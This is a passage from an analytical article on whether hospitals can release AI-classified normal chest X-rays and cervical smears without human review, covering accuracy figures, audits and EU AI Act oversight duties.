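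The original American approval excluded slides that the laboratory had designated high risk, whereas English laboratories could include samples from women with earlier abnormal results. The Manchester figures support the American rule, since limiting the machine to routine samples cut the share of missed disease from 3.1% to less than 1%.

The government withdrew the guide in January 2020. The notice on *Cervical screening* (2013) gives the reason that the programme no longer used the equipment, and mentions no safety concern. *Reviewing historic SurePath slides* explains that by December 2019 all English laboratories had switched to testing first for the human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancers. They had also switched to a type of slide for which the programme had not validated the machine.

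Newer software may do better, but the figure usually reported, the share of normal classifications that cytologists confirm, is a poor test because it is high whenever most smears are normal. *The artificial intelligence-assisted cytology diagnostic system in large-scale cervical cancer screening* covers 0.7 million women and reports that cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that AI classified as normal. If 95% of women have normal smears, software that called every smear normal would be right 95% of the time.

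### Chest X-rays reported as normal

Chest X-rays are another candidate for release without review, because doctors order them in huge numbers and many show nothing wrong. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal X-rays from abnormal ones. The share of X-rays that the software could handle alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% and averaged 42.3%. Pooled sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays that the software flagged, was 97.8% (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). Pooled specificity, the share of normal X-rays that it recognised as normal, was 94.8%, with a much wider interval of 53.0% to 99.7%.

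Much of the range in the first figure comes from the patients. The software can release a large share of X-rays only if a large share are normal. If *π* is the share of abnormal X-rays, then

share released = (1 − *π*) × specificity + *π* × (1 − sensitivity).

At the pooled accuracy, software would release about 95% of X-rays in a population where 0.2% are abnormal, 53% where 45% are abnormal, and 16% where 85% are abnormal. Three of the studies reported figures close to these, although they used different software. The table shows six of the studies. Its first and last columns of figures are calculated from Vasilev and colleagues' counts.

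| Patients | Abnormal X-rays | Sensitivity | Released as normal | Abnormal among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 0.3% | 66.7% | 99.8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 96.2% | 71.5% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Health screening, South Korea | 11% | 97.2% | 42.9% | 1 in 140 |
| Preventive examinations, Moscow | 45% | 99.9% | 54.8% | 1 in 1,090 |
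| Hospital patients, Singapore | 61% | 97.6% | 28.6% | 1 in 20 |
| Hospital patients, Britain | 85% | 99.6% | 15.0% | 1 in 45 |

The Indian software released nearly every X-ray, and only one in 1,000 of those released was abnormal, but it missed a third of all abnormal X-rays. This was possible because so few people had anything wrong. If the software had released every X-ray without analysing any, the error rate would have been only three in 1,000. In a healthy population, a low error rate among released results is therefore weak evidence that the software works.

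The average of 42.3% is not very useful either. Vasilev and colleagues call it weighted, but it equals the plain mean of the 12 data sets in the 11 studies, so a set of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighted by the number of X-rays, the average would be about 77%. One of the 12 figures also appears to be wrong. Vasilev and colleagues give 28.0% for a Danish study, but that is the share of *normal* X-rays that the software released. The study's counts imply that the software released 8.5% of all X-rays. A hospital could better estimate how much work it would save by putting its own share of abnormal X-rays into the formula.

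### Ten thousand X-rays

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, 40% of them abnormal, and uses software with the pooled accuracy. The second column of figures is for a screening service that uses the same software but where 5% of the X-rays are abnormal.

| | 40% abnormal | 5% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays | 4,000 | 500 |
| Abnormal X-rays released as normal | 88 | 11 |
| Normal X-rays released | 5,688 | 9,006 |
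| Share of all X-rays released | 58% | 90% |
| Abnormal among those released | 1 in 66 | 1 in 820 |

The screening service saves more work and misses fewer abnormalities. With the invented costs from the sleep-recording example, the screening service's released X-rays would be safe enough to leave unread, but the hospital's would on average need a quick check.

The estimate of 88 missed abnormalities ranges from 36 to 208 over the confidence interval for sensitivity. The pooled accuracy may also be too high for hospital patients, for whom Vasilev and colleagues estimate a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 70%. At those values, 152 of 4,352 released X-rays, or one in 29, would contain a missed abnormality.

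The findings on the missed X-rays matter more than the number missed. Most of the studies counted an X-ray as abnormal if it showed any finding on a list, and the lists had between nine and 75 entries. A healed rib fracture and an early lung cancer could therefore each count as one miss. If all 88 missed X-rays showed only old fractures, releasing them would do almost no harm, but if five showed treatable cancers, the hospital would probably not accept the system. A pooled sensitivity doesn't distinguish these cases, so a hospital deciding on release needs separate sensitivities for the findings that would change a patient's treatment. The most dangerous findings may be too rare to measure sensitivity for them well.

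### The half-million X-rays from Moscow

Only two of the 11 studies tested software prospectively on the normal flow of patients. The larger, published in 2025, covered 575,549 preventive examinations in Moscow. The software released 54.8% of them, and the researchers calculated that costs fell by 43.7% over five months. Vasilev and colleagues treat 54.8% as a realistic benchmark.

The study's accuracy figures are hard to accept as they stand. According to the review, the software flagged 260,058 X-rays without a single false alarm. This would mean that about 45% of the X-rays were abnormal, but the review gives the usual share as 1% to 20%. One possible explanation is that every flagged X-ray was counted as abnormal, either in the study or in the reviewers' reconstruction of its counts. That would inflate the sensitivity as well. The 290 missed abnormalities are about 0.1% of 260,348 abnormal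 X-rays, which gives a sensitivity of 99.9%. If only 5% of the patients had an abnormality, the missed ones would be 1% of the abnormal X-rays, and the sensitivity would be 99.0%, which is still very good. At a prevalence of 1%, it would be 95%.

The same researcher led both the review and the Moscow study. The review concludes that such systems are "ready to be implemented in clinical practice", although it rates the certainty of its evidence as low, partly because five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias. The evidence justifies careful trials of releasing screening results without review, with someone checking the released X-rays, but not applying the pooled figures to a new hospital.

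The Moscow researchers also proposed having two independent programs read each X-ray and releasing the result without review only if both classify it as normal. They estimate that this would still save 40.4% of costs, and according to the review it should eliminate all clinically significant errors. That would require the two programs never to miss the same abnormality. If each independently missed 2.2% of abnormalities, both would miss about two of the 4,000 in the example. But programs trained on similar X-rays may well miss the same faint tumours, much as pathologists who share an AI tend to make the same mistakes.

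### What radiologists would have missed

Radiologists would also have missed some of those 88 abnormalities, so they shouldn't all be counted against the software. In the Danish study, the software flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while radiologists identified 72.3% in their original reports. In an American study, the figures were 98% and 48% on one data set and 95% and 54% on another.

These comparisons make the software look better than it is. On the first data set in the American study, it recognised only 38% of normal X-rays as normal, compared with 96% for the radiologists. It could flag nearly every abnormal X-ray because it also flagged most of the normal ones. A radiologist who did that would send many healthy people for further tests. If the software only decides which X-rays a radiologist should read, flagging normal ones just adds reading time.

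A fairer measure is the number of additional abnormalities that would be missed if the hospital released X-rays without review. Suppose its radiologists catch 72.3% of abnormalities, as in the Danish reports, regardless of how the software classifies the X-ray. If they read all 10,000 X-rays, they would miss 1,108 of the 4,000. With release, the software would miss 88 and the radiologists would miss 1,084 of the remaining 3,912, for a total of 1,172. Release therefore adds 64 missed abnormalities, an increase of about 6%.

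The radiologists could make up for this if their sensitivity on the flagged X-rays rose from 72.3% to 73.9%. That is a small improvement to expect, given that they would have less than half as many X-rays to read and most of these would be abnormal. Vasilev and colleagues suggest that long runs of normal X-rays make radiologists more likely to miss something. But no study in the review shows that radiologists improve when software removes the normal X-rays, and a hospital might use the time saved to give them other work.

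### Auditing results that nobody read

Once a hospital releases results without review, it no longer learns about errors from daily work. It has to look for them, and different methods can detect different errors.

The easiest check is to track the share of results released, as the English laboratories did. It needs no extra reading and quickly reveals a shift in scores like the one at the London breast screening sites, but it can miss a serious loss of accuracy. If the sensitivity of the X-ray software in the hospital example dropped from 97.8% to 90%, missed abnormalities would rise from 88 to 400. The share released would rise only from 57.8% to 60.9%, too little to trigger an alarm set at five percentage points.

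Re-reading a random sample works better here. Among 300 released X-rays, a radiologist who recognises 72% of abnormalities would find about three before the drop in sensitivity and 14 after it. In the screening service, where 5% of X-rays are abnormal, the same audit would usually find none before the drop and about one after it, so it would need a sample about 12 times as large to find as many as the first audit. Releasing X-rays without review therefore saves the most work in the populations where errors are hardest to detect. Auditors can find more errors per reading by choosing X-rays that scored just below the threshold, but they would then miss abnormal X-rays that scored far below it.

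The third method starts from patients who later turn out to be ill. A hospital that links its released X-rays to later diagnoses of lung cancer can check which tumours were already visible. English cervical screening has a procedure of this kind, in which laboratories re-examine a woman's old slides and offer her the results. This method can reveal misses that a second reader would also have overlooked, but it is slow, and the software may have released thousands more results by the time a pattern emerges.

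### What the law requires

European law doesn't require a person to read every result. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article requires separate confirmation by at least two people only for certain systems that identify individuals from their faces or other biometric data.

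A hospital that releases normal X-rays could argue that audits, alarms and the power to switch the software off meet this standard. The standard could also be read more strictly, because nobody can reverse an output that nobody has seen. The English smear rules suggest what a defensible arrangement might look like. Under those rules, a named consultant was responsible, and the laboratory received regular figures on the machine's performance and had to stop relying on the machine at a fixed point.

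Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that a hospital must itself assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In a survey they cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. They write that these duties begin in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices.

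Medical software also needs certification under the EU's separate rules for medical devices, and some products already have it for use without a human reader. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European CE mark for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds no abnormality. In the United States, the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs without a specialist's interpretation. The FDA has mostly cleared chest X-ray software for narrower uses, such as moving urgent cases up a radiologist's list. A product's legal status determines how a hospital may use it, but does not show how often it will be wrong on that hospital's patients.

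### Whether to remove the reader

In *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) argue that full automation can be justified for some tasks if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. They point out that requiring professionals to review every AI recommendation could cancel the gain in efficiency. Review can also fail, as it did in the smear trial when screeners overlooked abnormal cells that the machine had shown them. If a human reader adds little safety, their time may do more good on difficult cases. Releasing normal results without review also shortens the wait for patients.

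However, a badly set software threshold affects every patient until someone notices, whereas a tired radiologist misses things only on her own list for an afternoon. A human reader may also see something the software was never trained to find, or connect a faint shadow with the symptoms in the referral letter. Some patients may want a human involved. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues mention a proposed European charter that would give patients a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions.

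Clinicians might also lose skills, a worry that also applied to pathologists who would see fewer normal bowel samples. Singapore's National University Health System has introduced periods in which staff work without AI, although the head of its AI office doubts that loss of skill is inevitable. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues would prefer to decide for each skill whether clinicians need to keep it. If a hospital releases X-ray results without review, its clinicians clearly need to keep the skill of reading normal X-rays, because the hospital needs it for its audits.

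Releasing results without review is easiest to justify in routine screening, where few people are ill and the hospital has tested the software on its own patients. It is much harder to justify for hospital patients with symptoms, because the software would release fewer of their results and get more of them wrong. Either way, the hospital must be able to go back to having people read every X-ray or slide. The English laboratories had to do this whenever the machine's figures moved too far, and they could do so only while they still employed enough screeners to read the extra slides.
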